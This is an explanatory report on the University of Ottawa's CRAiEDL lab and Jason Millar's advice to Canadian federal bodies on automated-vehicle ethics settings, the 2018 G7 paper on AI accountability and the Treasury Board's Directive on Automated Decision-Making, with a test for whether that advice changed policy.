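# CRAiEDL and Jason Millar's policy work with the Canadian government on AI and automation

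## The lab, its director and the ways academics advise Ottawa

The Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL) is a research lab at the University of Ottawa that studies the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence and tries to apply the results to engineering and public policy. Its director, Jason Millar, is an engineer and philosopher who holds a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship. Since about 2016, Millar has advised or addressed federal bodies on automated vehicles (vehicles whose software does some or all of the driving), accountability for what AI systems do, military robots, and COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. There is little public record of whether this advice changed any federal rule or guideline.

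### What the lab is and when it began

The University of Ottawa's page *Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab* describes research that connects ethics, engineering practice and policy. The lab develops concepts, frameworks and tools for students, start-ups, companies and policymakers, and it works with outside groups on what the university calls "general and industry-specific policy thinking". The page presents policy work as one of the lab's aims but names no department, bill or consultation, so it is not evidence of any particular advice.

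The lab's equipment money came from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, a non-profit that the federal government created to fund research infrastructure. The foundation's *John R. Evans Leaders Fund*, a list of awards to Ontario universities, gives the lab's maximum contribution as $39,390. That was the smallest of the University of Ottawa's four awards in the round, and only one of the 114 Ontario projects, a driving simulator at Lakehead University, received less. The foundation typically covers up to 40 percent of a project's infrastructure costs, and universities find the rest elsewhere (Canada Foundation for Innovation, 2025). If the same ceiling applied to the lab's award, the whole installation would have cost at least about $98,000.

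This federal money came from a fund that supports laboratories and equipment, as the foundation explained in *Government of Canada invests in cutting-edge tools for universities*, and the 2019 round paid for 261 projects at 40 universities. Most of those projects had no connection to public policy, so the grant does not show whether anyone in government wanted the lab's advice.

The university gives no founding date for CRAiEDL, though that date would settle who should have the credit for Millar's earlier work. The earliest dated record of the lab by name is the CFI award, and Queen's University, in *Investing in cutting-edge tools and infrastructure for research* (2019), dates the announcement of that round to August 12, 2019. The University of Ottawa (2019) lists the news of Millar's chair slightly earlier, under June 17. The university's full announcement of the chair did not mention the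 lab, but it already credited Millar with a co-authored discussion paper for a 2018 G7 meeting on AI and with testimony on military robots at the Senate and the United Nations. Plans for the lab are presumably older than the award, since someone must have applied for the equipment money before August. Even so, the G7 paper and the Senate appearance should be credited to Millar and any co-authors, not to CRAiEDL. For work after the summer of 2019, it is sensible to credit the lab only where a document carries its name.

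### Millar's career and research chair

Millar earned a degree in engineering physics at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, then designed communications technology and aerospace electronics for several years. He returned to university to study philosophy at the University of Ottawa, according to the university's *The Centre for Law, Technology and Society welcomes Jason Millar*. During his master's degree he analysed technology policy for Canada's federal privacy watchdog, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, according to the Ian R. Kerr Archive's *Jason Millar*, so he had worked on federal technology policy before he began to comment on it as an academic. He earned his doctorate in philosophy at Queen's and taught philosophy at Carleton University in Ottawa. By then he was researching driverless cars, implantable medical devices and drones, and in particular the problems caused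 by what he calls "socially awkward technology", machines that fit badly into the settings where people use them. He then held postdoctoral fellowships at the University of Ottawa, under the law professor Ian Kerr, and at Stanford. The University of Ottawa's Faculty of Engineering later hired him, and he received tenure and promotion to associate professor on May 1, 2023, according to the university's *Dr. Jason Millar receives tenure* (2023).

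Millar's chair is a Tier 2 chair, the kind meant for emerging researchers. According to the McGill Reporter's *Seventeen McGill researchers announced as Canada Research Chairs*, such a chair provides $120,000 a year for five years and is renewable once at $100,000 a year. When Millar first received the chair in 2019, its objectives were to investigate emerging ethical issues in robotics and AI, to involve engineers in research on ethically informed design, and to research "ethically-aligned policy". The University of Ottawa lists similar aims for the renewed chair, worded more practically. Millar is to investigate emerging and ongoing ethical issues, to develop design frameworks, tools and methods that engineers can use, and to develop "policy and policy tools" for the responsible governance of robotics and AI. The change in wording from researching policy to developing it is small, but it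 makes producing usable policy material an explicit goal, against which a reader can fairly compare the results.

The University of Ottawa announced Millar's renewal in an undated notice, together with a new chair for Xiangfei Meng, a researcher in population health data. Meng's equipment award appears in the CFI's October 2025 round for chairholders. SFU News, in *SFU scholars advancing innovation and equity named Canada Research Chairs* (2025), dates the federal announcement of that round of new and renewed chairs to October 22, 2025, so Millar's renewal very probably became public the same day. His second term may have started well before then, because a five-year term that began in 2019 would have run out in 2024.

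### Who decides what

Advice can change a rule only if it reaches someone with the power to write that rule, and in Canada that power is scattered.

Vehicles are the clearest case of divided authority. Transport Canada, a federal department, sets safety requirements for new and imported vehicles. The provinces and territories license drivers, register vehicles, write the rules of the road and decide whether a company may test an automated vehicle on public streets. Ontario, for instance, opened a pilot program in 2016. An ethicist who wants carmakers to disclose how their software behaves in an emergency can therefore make the case to the federal government, but getting a trained person behind the wheel during all road trials would also require persuading ten provinces and three territories.

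Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the main federal department for AI in the wider economy. It is responsible for industry and was behind the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposed law that Parliament never passed. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets administrative rules for departments, is responsible for the government's own use of AI. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions. A proposal about how immigration officers should use a program that sorts visa applications is therefore a matter for the Treasury Board, but one about how a private employer should use a program that sorts job applications is not. Military robots fall to other departments. National Defence decides what the armed forces acquire and how they use it, and Global Affairs Canada leads for Canada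 in international negotiations over weapons.

The texts these bodies produce also differ in legal force. A department can issue or revise guidance fairly quickly on its own authority, and companies are usually free to ignore it. Regulations are binding, and the government publishes them in the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal, normally with a statement that summarizes the consultations behind them. A statute must pass both houses of Parliament. Other things being equal, a single expert has the best chance of shaping guidance, but an outsider is most likely to find an explanation of a text's wording in the regulatory record.

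Parliamentary committees are a separate channel for advice. Members of the House of Commons or the Senate call witnesses, question them and write reports, but a committee can only recommend. A House committee may ask the government to respond within 120 days, and the government may reject the recommendations in its response. If a committee amends a bill, the amendment stands only if the full chamber accepts it. A witness whose proposal appears in a committee's recommendations has persuaded some parliamentarians, but the proposal is not yet federal policy.

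### How advice reaches government, and what it leaves behind

Most readers would first meet Millar's policy work in university biographies, which list several kinds of advice together. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Jason Millar* mentions the G7 discussion paper, testimony at the Senate and the UN, policy reports, consulting on autonomous vehicles and articles in publications including the *Hill Times*, an Ottawa newspaper on politics and government. The University of Ottawa's *Jason Millar* repeats several of the same sentences almost word for word. The two biographies evidently share a text, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both describe the vehicle consulting only as international and name no client, so it is unclear whether any of the clients was a Canadian department.

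The activities on such a list differ a good deal in how close they bring an academic to a decision. When officials ask for a paper, they have chosen the question, and somebody in government presumably wanted the answer. The paper is easy to trace because it has a date and named authors, sometimes includes a line about who commissioned it, and, if the fee was above $10,000, appears in the government's public contract disclosures. But it does not establish that the government agreed with it. Departments regularly circulate discussion papers whose conclusions they do not intend to adopt, and a paper that a country brings to an international meeting may still represent only its authors' views.

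Expert panels also begin with a question from government, at least at the Council of Canadian Academies (CCA), a non-profit body that convenes panels to assess evidence. The CCA's work on connected and automated vehicles is relevant to Millar. The final report lists the panel's members, so participation is easy to confirm, but individual influence is hard to trace because the panel signs the report as a group and outsiders can't tell which member argued for which paragraph. CCA panels also generally assess the evidence and leave recommendations to others.

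Of the ways academics advise Ottawa, formal committee hearings can leave the fullest record. They produce minutes, a list of witnesses and a transcript, so readers can check what a witness said and how members reacted. Senators and MPs also invite experts to caucus sessions, round tables and breakfast talks, which may leave only a notice or a video. A biography may call either kind of appearance "testimony", but a committee can put a witness's proposal into a report that the government may have to answer, while a caucus session has no such route.

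Academics usually make written submissions on their own initiative, in response to an open call. Committees post many of the briefs they receive. Departments more often publish a summary of what they heard, which tends to group comments by theme and omit names, so readers usually can't connect a particular submission to a particular decision. Academics can also write newspaper articles without an invitation. An article shows that its author took a public position on a certain date, but not that an official read it.

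Some advice leaves no public record because academics give it to officials by phone or in conversation at conferences. A request under the Access to Information Act can sometimes uncover emails, but the Act excludes cabinet confidences for twenty years.

### A test of effect

The same three-step test can be applied to each case. The first step, participation, requires a record, preferably from a source other than Millar or his employer, showing that he gave the advice and in what role. The second, citation, requires a government or parliamentary text that names the advice or its author. The third and hardest, change, requires an earlier text or at least an earlier policy, a later version that differs, and a public document that links the difference to the advice. Only a case that passes the third step has a traceable effect.

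A department can easily cite academics without changing its policy. It may cite a professor in a background section and then do what it had already planned, or cite a panel's report for a statistic and ignore the argument around it.

Similar wording in an academic article and a later government document is not enough to show that the article influenced the government. Suppose a professor argues in a March article that delivery robots on sidewalks should sound a warning before they reverse, and in October a department publishes guidance that they "should sound a warning before reversing". An official could have read the article and copied the idea. But the department's staff could also have written that sentence in January, after reading a forklift safety standard that the professor had read too, in which case the article had no effect. The two published texts would be the same either way.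 The January draft would settle the question, as would a consultation report that credits the professor.

Transparency, accountability and human oversight appear in so many AI policy documents, in so many countries, that almost any two of them will share some phrasing. The more common an idea already was when Millar put it forward, the weaker the evidence of his influence when it appears in a later document.

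The test is strict and will miss some influence. Civil servants seldom add footnotes to guidance, and if an expert persuades a department to drop a bad clause before publication, the public record won't show the change. When a case fails at the last step, the public record shows no effect, but private influence remains possible. That possibility isn't enough to credit Millar or the lab with influence, since it applies to every other expert who spoke to the same officials.

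## Automated and connected vehicles

In March 2016, the federal budget set aside $7.3 million over two years for motor vehicle safety, part of it to develop rules for automated vehicles. Millar, then at Carleton University, responded in an interview for The Canadian Press' *Driverless Car Makers, Government Regulators, Face Ethical Dilemma* (2016). He wanted governments to play a greater role in programming driverless vehicles because, he argued, automakers lack the expertise to decide how a car should swerve to avoid an accident. The interview predates any record of CRAiEDL, so the argument is Millar's rather than the lab's.

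### Ethics settings and who chooses them

"Ethical decision-making is not an engineering problem," Millar said in a longer version of the story on CTV News. That February, one of Google's test cars had collided with a bus in California. Google accepted part of the blame and adjusted its software so that its cars would expect buses to give way less often than other vehicles. Engineers are well placed to fix that kind of misjudgment by improving the car's predictions, but more data won't tell them whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian when it can't protect both. Millar argued that government "cannot assume that Google is an expert" on such questions.

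To avoid the problem, some jurisdictions, including California, were considering having the car hand control back to a human in treacherous conditions. Millar said that engineers broadly regarded this as a bad design choice, since a driver who has stopped watching the road cannot suddenly take over. Andrew Murie, the head of Mothers Against Drunk Driving Canada, added that people who use the car because they are drunk should not have to drive it. If the car can't return the decision to a person, its software must already be programmed to make it.

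An "ethics setting" is an adjustable rule for how a car trades one person's risk against another's. Suppose a car with one passenger comes around a bend and finds a pedestrian in its lane. The software estimates that braking in a straight line would leave the pedestrian with a 40 percent chance of dying and the passenger with almost none. Swerving into a barrier would spare the pedestrian but give the passenger a 10 percent chance of dying. Software that counts both lives equally will swerve, since 10 is less than 40. If the owner can choose a weight, *w*, for the passenger's life relative to the pedestrian's, the car compares 0.40 with 0.10 × *w* and swerves only when *w* is below 4. If the owner is the passenger and sets *w* to 5, the car will brake in a straight line, exposing the pedestrian to a 40 percent risk of death to spare the owner a 10 percent risk.

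These figures are invented, and real driving software doesn't have to contain a single number like *w*. Still, a car that always brakes in a straight line behaves in this case as if *w* were 4 or more, even if nobody at the company discussed it. Leaving out the dial leaves that choice with the designers.

Millar had objected to that two years earlier in the Robohub essay *An ethical dilemma* (2014). His example was the "tunnel problem", in which a child trips and falls at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. He compared this to end-of-life choices in medicine, where patients decide whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation and doctors generally may not decide for them. On this view, a designer who settles the tunnel problem for every buyer is being paternalistic. Millar proposed a proportional test, also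 based on medical practice, under which only sufficiently serious choices would need the driver's input.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas a driver who tells the car never to swerve risks the child's. Medical consent therefore supports letting people sacrifice themselves much more than it supports letting them protect themselves by endangering a bystander. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, also warned that owners who choose the setting may end up solely responsible for the result, while the manufacturer escapes blame.

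By 2016 Millar was stressing government more than the driver. The two positions are compatible if, for example, a regulator caps *w* at 2 and owners choose freely below the cap, though he did not explicitly propose this arrangement in either piece. The medical comparison is weakest for pedestrians, and government has its best claim to authority there, because they never agreed to the owner's setting and have no other representative in the design process.

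Advocates for the technology and automotive sectors urged Ottawa to "tread lightly", as CTV News reported, without explaining their reasons in detail. The usual worry is that early rules slow innovation by fixing requirements while the technology is still changing. Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths if the machines turn out to drive better than people. Millar had already accepted part of this in 2014, when he warned that requiring driver input in every scenario would hold back a technology that could reduce crashes. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith made the same point more sharply in *A future of driverless rides draws closer* (Forster, 2026), saying that he was concerned about automated driving but terrified of human driving. This is a good argument against writing a value for *w* into law in 2016, but a weaker one against asking companies to disclose what their cars will do, because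 disclosure would not dictate how the cars are engineered.

### The Senate study and the advisory group

The transport minister asked a Senate committee in February 2016 to study automated vehicles, according to Transport Canada's *Vehicle of the future advisory group* (2021). The request came before Millar's interview, so the April news story cannot have prompted it.

The result was the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' report *Driving Change* (2018). Its witness list covers hearings from February to October 2017 and includes automakers, insurers, privacy specialists and several professors, but not Millar. The list omits the written submissions the committee also received, so it shows only that he did not appear in person. One witness told the senators that Ottawa had a foot on the gas and a foot on the brake, with ISED promoting research while Transport Canada worried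 about safety. The committee recommended that the two departments form a joint policy unit, and that Transport Canada "urgently develop vehicle safety guidelines" for designers. The report's chapters have headings for radio spectrum and insurance, but none for ethics.

In response, the government set up the Vehicle of the Future Advisory Group in November 2018, led jointly by Transport Canada and ISED. Five expert working groups met from February to June 2019. Transport Canada lists "Jason Millar, University of Ottawa (as an individual)" among the 24 members of the group on data privacy and security. This is the clearest public record of Millar advising a body that Transport Canada helped to run. He represented neither the university nor CRAiEDL, so credit for this role belongs to him alone.

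The privacy group was an odd place for a specialist in the ethics of crashes, because the safety and security group, co-chaired by a Transport Canada official, advised the department on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The advisory group did, however, include "ethical considerations" among the subjects that the privacy experts might take up. The safety and security group's 22 listed members came mostly from carmakers, suppliers, motoring and insurance associations and governments, and none was listed as coming from a university.

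The main proposal from Millar's group was a privacy code of practice for connected vehicles, which exchange data wirelessly with other vehicles, roads or networks. Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), applies to every industry and is deliberately broad, so a carmaker may struggle to work out what it requires in a specific case, such as when a driver pairs a phone with a rental car and the contact list stays in the dashboard after the car is returned. The group wanted to start from practical cases like this. For each service, the code's drafters would trace which company receives which data, then separate the data a vehicle needs to drive safely from the data a company merely finds useful.

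Members left open whether the code should be mandatory for companies. A mandatory code would treat all firms alike, while a voluntary one would be easier to adapt. They also described a compromise in which companies would adopt the code voluntarily and government would later make the widely accepted parts mandatory. Even a voluntary code could gain legal weight if courts and regulators began to use it to judge whether a company had acted reasonably.

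Little of this was new in 2019. The federal privacy commissioner's office had already called for a code for these vehicles, and the French data protection authority had issued a similar package for connected cars in 2018. The working group mostly added detail on how to draft such a code. Transport Canada published the proposal under the group's name, without indicating who had argued for what.

### The Council of Canadian Academies panel

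ISED's minister asked the Council of Canadian Academies a broader question about how present decisions would shape the way connected and automated vehicles, and shared services such as ride-hailing, would operate in Canada. The council answered in *Choosing Canada's Automotive Future* (2021).

Jeannette Montufar, the head of a transportation consulting firm, chaired a panel of twelve. The members included engineers, a political scientist, a researcher in physical activity, a General Motors executive and a former IBM manager. Millar was the only member whose listed position was in ethics. The panel worked from published research, government documents and interviews with industry and other interested groups. It looked ten years ahead and assumed that most automated vehicles would be electric and shared. Twelve outside reviewers commented on a draft in confidence. Neither they nor ISED, which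 had asked for the study, had to endorse the findings.

The panel expected better sensors and more automation to reduce collisions caused by human error, but thought the full benefits of the technology were unlikely to arrive for several decades. A car that can drive anywhere without human help was still out of reach. The panel expected the first commercial vehicles to run slowly, under remote supervision, on fixed routes or in small areas such as a campus.

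The panel thought automated vehicles could help older adults, children, people with limited mobility and neighbourhoods with poor public transit. But cities would benefit first, because shared services need enough customers close together and connected vehicles need good networks. The panel suggested that government might have to step in again for rural Canada, as it once did to bring electricity and telephones there. In its summary of the report, the University of Ottawa highlighted the finding that the environmental and health benefits depend more on how people travel than on advances in the technology. For example, replacing a bus trip with a shared electric car may leave a city worse off.

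The panel treated data, privacy and cybersecurity as a single policy area. It expected vehicles to exchange information with roads, phones and wearable devices for purposes ranging from traffic management to payment and entertainment. It saw opportunities for Canadian firms in software, shared transport and infrastructure, helped by the country's strength in car manufacturing and information technology. The senators had earlier warned that hundreds of thousands of jobs could disappear in sectors that employed more than 1.1 million people.

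These findings are the whole panel's. Any one member's influence is even harder to trace than usual because the same people took part at several stages. Denis Gingras, an engineering professor at Sherbrooke, testified to the Senate committee, joined the advisory group and sat on the CCA panel. David Ticoll of the University of Toronto and Wendy Doyle of Alberta's transport ministry also testified and joined the advisory group, then reviewed the CCA draft. An idea that appeared in all three places could have come from any of these people, or from the industry associations that also took part throughout.

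### Federal frameworks and testing guidelines

Transport Canada's main policy statement was *Canada’s Safety Framework for Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2019), which the department updated in February 2025 as *Canada’s Safety Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles 2.0*. Both editions have the same five guiding principles: safety and security, a modern approach to regulation, engagement, clear oversight and continuous improvement. Neither edition includes ethics as a guiding principle or has a section on it.

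In 2019, the department defined its safety goal through "Vision Zero", the aim of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. This goal doesn't settle the ethical question, because it is a target for the total, while ethics settings concern how danger is divided between people inside cars and people outside them. Until a country reaches zero, the total can fall while the remaining danger shifts to people outside cars, and a regulator who tracks only the total would count this as progress.

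The 2019 edition promised "timely, thorough and transparent engagement" with a range of stakeholders. Version 2.0 added the results of opinion research on how well Canadians understood the technology and how much they trusted it, along with online information for consumers. Such research can measure whether people feel safe in an automated car, but it doesn't address the question that concerned Millar in 2016, which was who has the authority to decide whom the car protects.

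Under Canada's self-certification system, manufacturers make the first judgment about risk. They test their own vehicles against the federal standards and keep records to prove compliance. Transport Canada inspects, investigates defects and can order a company to correct them. The minister can exempt a new kind of vehicle from particular standards. The biggest change between the two editions was in enforcement. Since October 2023, the department has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

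Transport Canada's *Guidelines for testing automated driving systems in Canada* make the organization that runs a road trial responsible for its safety. Provinces and territories may add their own conditions, which override the federal advice. The current version replaced one from 2018 and gives more guidance on choosing routes, training safety drivers, protecting passengers and supervising vehicles remotely. It treats communication with the public and safe interaction with other road users as part of running a trial well. It does not set up a process for residents to decide whether their street should host a trial.

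Companies must follow the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, its regulations and the federal safety standards, but the two frameworks are not binding. The testing guidelines are best practices, though they also explain mandatory import rules. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the national testing guidelines lack the force of regulations.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

Canada still has no federal safety standard written for automated driving systems. It co-sponsored the first global rules for these systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on June 24, 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained that the rules will not become Canadian law until Transport Canada writes them, in whole or in part, into domestic requirements. Vorano (2026), in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, expected that to happen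 within the next few years.

The UN text requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must demonstrate this in a documented safety case, based on simulation and tests on tracks and real roads, and must report serious events after the vehicles go on sale. This standard for overall performance is demanding, but two cars could in principle both meet it while one protected its passengers more and the other protected pedestrians more.

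In the spring, before the vote, Transport Canada asked the public five questions about the draft: whether the rules would work, whether they were flexible enough, how they would affect innovation, whether they conflicted with existing law, and whether they missed any dangers specific to Canadian driving. None of the questions dealt with how a car should divide risk between people.

Provincial rules differ. Osler's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that British Columbia bars self-driving vehicles, even with a human on standby, unless the province specifically authorizes them. Québec lets the public use cars that need a human on standby if they are legal for sale in Canada. Ontario had approved 15 organizations for its testing program by June 2025, and the program expires in October 2027. Forster reported that no one in Canada could order a driverless ride as of October 2026, although the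 American company Waymo offered them in 15 US cities and was registered to lobby federal officials. Millar told Forster that companies had started in California partly because of its mild weather.

### Applying the test of effect

The advisory group's records and the CCA report both list Millar as a participant. No separate Transport Canada consultation with him or with CRAiEDL has turned up. He is not on the Senate witness list, and in their opening messages to the two safety frameworks and the testing guidelines, the ministers thank stakeholders without naming any individual.

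The privacy code comes closest to passing the second step, because a federal department published the working group's advice in its own document. That advice cannot have shaped the 2019 framework, which came out in February 2019, the month the working groups began to meet. It could have affected later policy, but no known public document credits the group with a change. Even if the federal government adopted a code, the privacy commissioner's earlier call for one would be at least as good an explanation. The CCA report has no known link to any change in federal rules either.

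Millar's 2016 argument does worse on the test because there is no federal standard for automated driving systems, and so no binding rule on ethics settings that he could have influenced. The coming standard may give him or the lab another chance to influence the rules, but their influence could be hard to trace because Transport Canada has said that, if it amends the regulations, it will remove names from the comments it received in 2026 before publishing them.

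## AI accountability and federal AI rules

Two months before the vehicle working groups first met, Millar and five co-authors presented *Accountability in AI* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the broader question of who should answer for what AI systems do. The Government of Canada had requested it for a G7 conference in Montreal on December 6, 2018, and Millar and his colleagues meant it as a starting point for the discussion there.

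### Who wrote the G7 paper

Millar and the law professor Ian Kerr were the authors from the University of Ottawa. Brent Barron and Rebecca Finlay were from CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and Kerr chaired its AI and society council. The Japanese authors were Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo and Kentaro Kotsuki of the IICP, the research institute of Japan's communications ministry. Co-leads from Canada and Japan ran the project with support from CIFAR and the ministry. The authors put an early draft online for public comment.

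A note at the front attributes the ideas to the authors or the people they consulted, not to either government. A footer in the French edition, *Responsabilité en matière d’IA* (Millar, Barron et al., 2018), marks it as a draft for discussion that does not represent the positions of the G7 or its members.

### Three meanings of accountability

The paper describes accountability as accepting responsibility for actions, decisions, products and policies, and being answerable for them. It identifies three senses in which writers on AI were using the word. Some meant a property of the software, so a loan program that can explain a refusal is more accountable than one that can't. Others were concerned with which individuals or groups must answer for a system's effects. The broadest sense covered the whole "sociotechnical system", meaning the organizations, rules and people involved in developing,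 buying and using the software. The paper's example of this broad sense is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a procedure that includes deciding who is responsible, among other things. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, modelled it on privacy impact assessments.

An example from Millar's own field shows why the broad sense matters. Millar and colleagues imagine a routine update to the software that routes a network of automated and connected vehicles, which could quickly shift risk among millions of people. To illustrate with invented numbers, an update might move some highway traffic onto residential streets, reducing expected road deaths in the city from 100 a year to 90 but raising expected pedestrian deaths, which are part of that total, from 20 to 30. Most people would be safer, but anyone who walks on those streets would be in more danger.

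Explainable software could show that it had rerouted the cars to reduce total deaths, and investigators could find the manager who approved the update. But residents would still have had no chance to object beforehand, and nobody would have decided whether ten fewer deaths overall justified ten more among pedestrians. Those decisions need a procedure outside the software. An ethics setting raises the same question for a single car, but a routing program applies one answer to a whole city.

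The authors warn that existing law, including tort and consumer protection, may be inadequate for decisions like this. They don't explain why, but one reason is probably that causation is hard to prove. The family of a pedestrian killed after the update could not easily show that the death was one of the extra ten rather than one of the 20 expected without it. The problem gets harder when AI systems are connected, because a fault in one may cause damage through another run by a different company.

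The World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit, had distinguished "algorithmic accountability", the duty of designers to provide evidence of potential or actual harm, from "algorithmic justice", the ability to obtain redress. It feared that a focus on redress would distract designers from preventing harm. Millar and colleagues accept this concern but add that too much emphasis on designers could displace the broader approach. In the routing case, a designer might foresee the pedestrian deaths but have no authority to decide whether to accept them.

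### Trust, trustworthiness and transparency

The paper rejects more trust as a goal in itself, although its subtitle refers to "greater social trust". It defines a system's trustworthiness as the extent to which the system reliably fulfils its designated purpose as expected. Trust is what people place in the system, and it can be too high or too low. According to the paper, people often over-trust news stories on social media and under-trust scientific publications, whereas passengers' trust in air travel is about right.

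Trusting AI too much and trusting it too little can both cause harm. The paper treats crashes of automated vehicles as cases of over-trust, in which the driver believed the car could do something it couldn't. People who trust AI too little because of fear or misinformation may miss its benefits. A campaign to raise public confidence in AI would therefore help them but endanger everyone else. The paper calls for accountability rules that bring trust into line with performance, and it argues that critics should examine existing practice as closely as they examine AI. For example, only testing both would show whether a flawed program that advises judges is worse than judges working alone.

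A weakness of the definition of trustworthiness is that it measures a system against its designated purpose, whether or not that purpose is good. An app built to keep teenagers scrolling late at night would be trustworthy if it did so reliably. The words "as expected" help a little, since parents may expect something else, but the paper doesn't specify whose expectations count.

Transparency lets outsiders scrutinize a system, but Millar and colleagues argue that it does not produce accountability without accompanying processes, principles and frameworks. If the city in the routing example published its code, a resident might discover why traffic on her street had doubled, but the traffic would stay unless an official had to hear her complaint and could order a change.

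### Questions and options for the G7

The paper set out seven questions for the conference under three headings. The questions under "principles" were what principles of accountability all sectors could share and how to identify the systems that need stricter rules. Those under "development" were how accountability rules could encourage AI that is both trustworthy and appropriately trusted, and how to balance accountability with innovation. Those under "instruments" were how to include diverse voices, whether regulation or a softer measure suits each use of AI, and how governments, companies, users and courts should divide the work across borders.

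The paper also lists five things the G7 could do:

- explore opening an emerging Canada-France study group on AI to other members
- endorse or write a declaration of ethical principles
- form a working group to share good practice, including on governments' own use of AI
- hold regular conferences like the one in Montreal
- support national accountability initiatives

None of these would have bound a company to do anything, though support for national initiatives might have led to binding rules later.

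The paper lists the consultation comments separately, in condensed or reworded form, and cautions that they are not necessarily its authors' views, so it would be a mistake to quote them as Millar's advice to the government. The comments contradict one another. One is that codes of conduct will not be enough and legal responses will be required, while another is that the principles governing AI should be non-regulatory so as not to hamper innovation. Other suggestions include insurance, a body modelled on research ethics boards or clinical trials, and a mechanism for stopping an AI system as soon as it causes damage. Outside these comments, the paper raises the choice between regulation and softer measures only as a question.

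### What followed the conference

About 150 people attended, all selected by G7 partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. EPIC's *Ian Kerr Presents at G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that Kerr presented the paper. EPIC, an American privacy organization that Kerr advised, is outside both the Canadian government and the University of Ottawa. According to the department's media advisory, *Minister Bains to attend G7 Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the breakout and plenary sessions were closed to journalists, so they could not have seen how participants reacted there. The department later issued a final summary report, which is the most likely place to find an official account of the discussion.

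One of the paper's five options came about, at least roughly. At the conference, Canada and France announced the mandate of an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, then tried to recruit other countries, especially G7 members. But the idea was older than the paper. The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada and Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) both trace the panel to a statement that Canada and France made on June 7, 2018. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI, which held its first summit in December 2020, covered in Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020).

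Accountability was also on the G7's agenda before the paper. A 2018 ministerial text in the archive of the G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, includes a call for "mechanisms to ensure the accountability of AI systems". Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 24 commitments on AI at the leaders' summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, that June, of which 21 dealt with risks. The leaders made one more in 2019, one in 2021, and none in 2020 or 2022. The 2019 commitment, to share research results and best practices and bring together international initiatives, closely follows the aims that Canada and France had set for their panel.

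In 2023, G7 leaders set up a working group on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The group resembles another of the paper's options, but it came five years after the paper and responded to a technology little known to the public in 2018. The G7 paper easily passes the first step of the test of effect, participation, but no known public document links it to a later G7 decision.

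### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making puts accountability into a procedure, much as the G7 paper recommends. But Millar and his colleagues cite a draft of the Directive that was already open for public comment. That draft already had rules on impact assessments, transparency and explanation, quality, human intervention, recourse and reporting, so the paper can't have been their source. Millar and his colleagues could have learned about impact assessments from AI Now, as could the civil servants. The paper could still have influenced changes between the draft and the final text, but no known public document credits it with any.

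The federal rules took effect on April 1, 2019, and departments had a year to comply, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021). Reviews were planned for every six months, which would have meant eleven by the start of 2025, but the government was then consulting on its fourth, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. After the third review, the government's chief information officer announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that the directive had been amended to strengthen transparency and accountability, protect against harm and ensure fairness.

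Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. The result determines which further requirements apply. The assessment is one practical answer to the G7 paper's question about which systems need stricter rules, although officials had started work on it before the paper raised that question at the conference.

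The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, says the Directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It can cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI, including systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. For example, a department must comply when software summarizes a benefit applicant's file for the officer deciding eligibility, but not when it summarizes an unclassified news article for colleagues. Research is exempt until the results affect real clients.

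The Directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces, but it does cover the Department of National Defence. National security systems are exempt, though the guide recommends that departments follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. The rules apply only to federal institutions, so a company or city would not have to assess the routing update in the G7 paper.

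### AIDA and the 2026 strategy

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have extended federal rules to businesses. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the private-sector privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. Critics objected that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

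The next government changed direction. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) reported that Evan Solomon, Canada's new AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone. The G7 was moving the same way. At that month's summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, leaders made 47 commitments in their AI statement, and by Kirton's count only eight referred to any risk.

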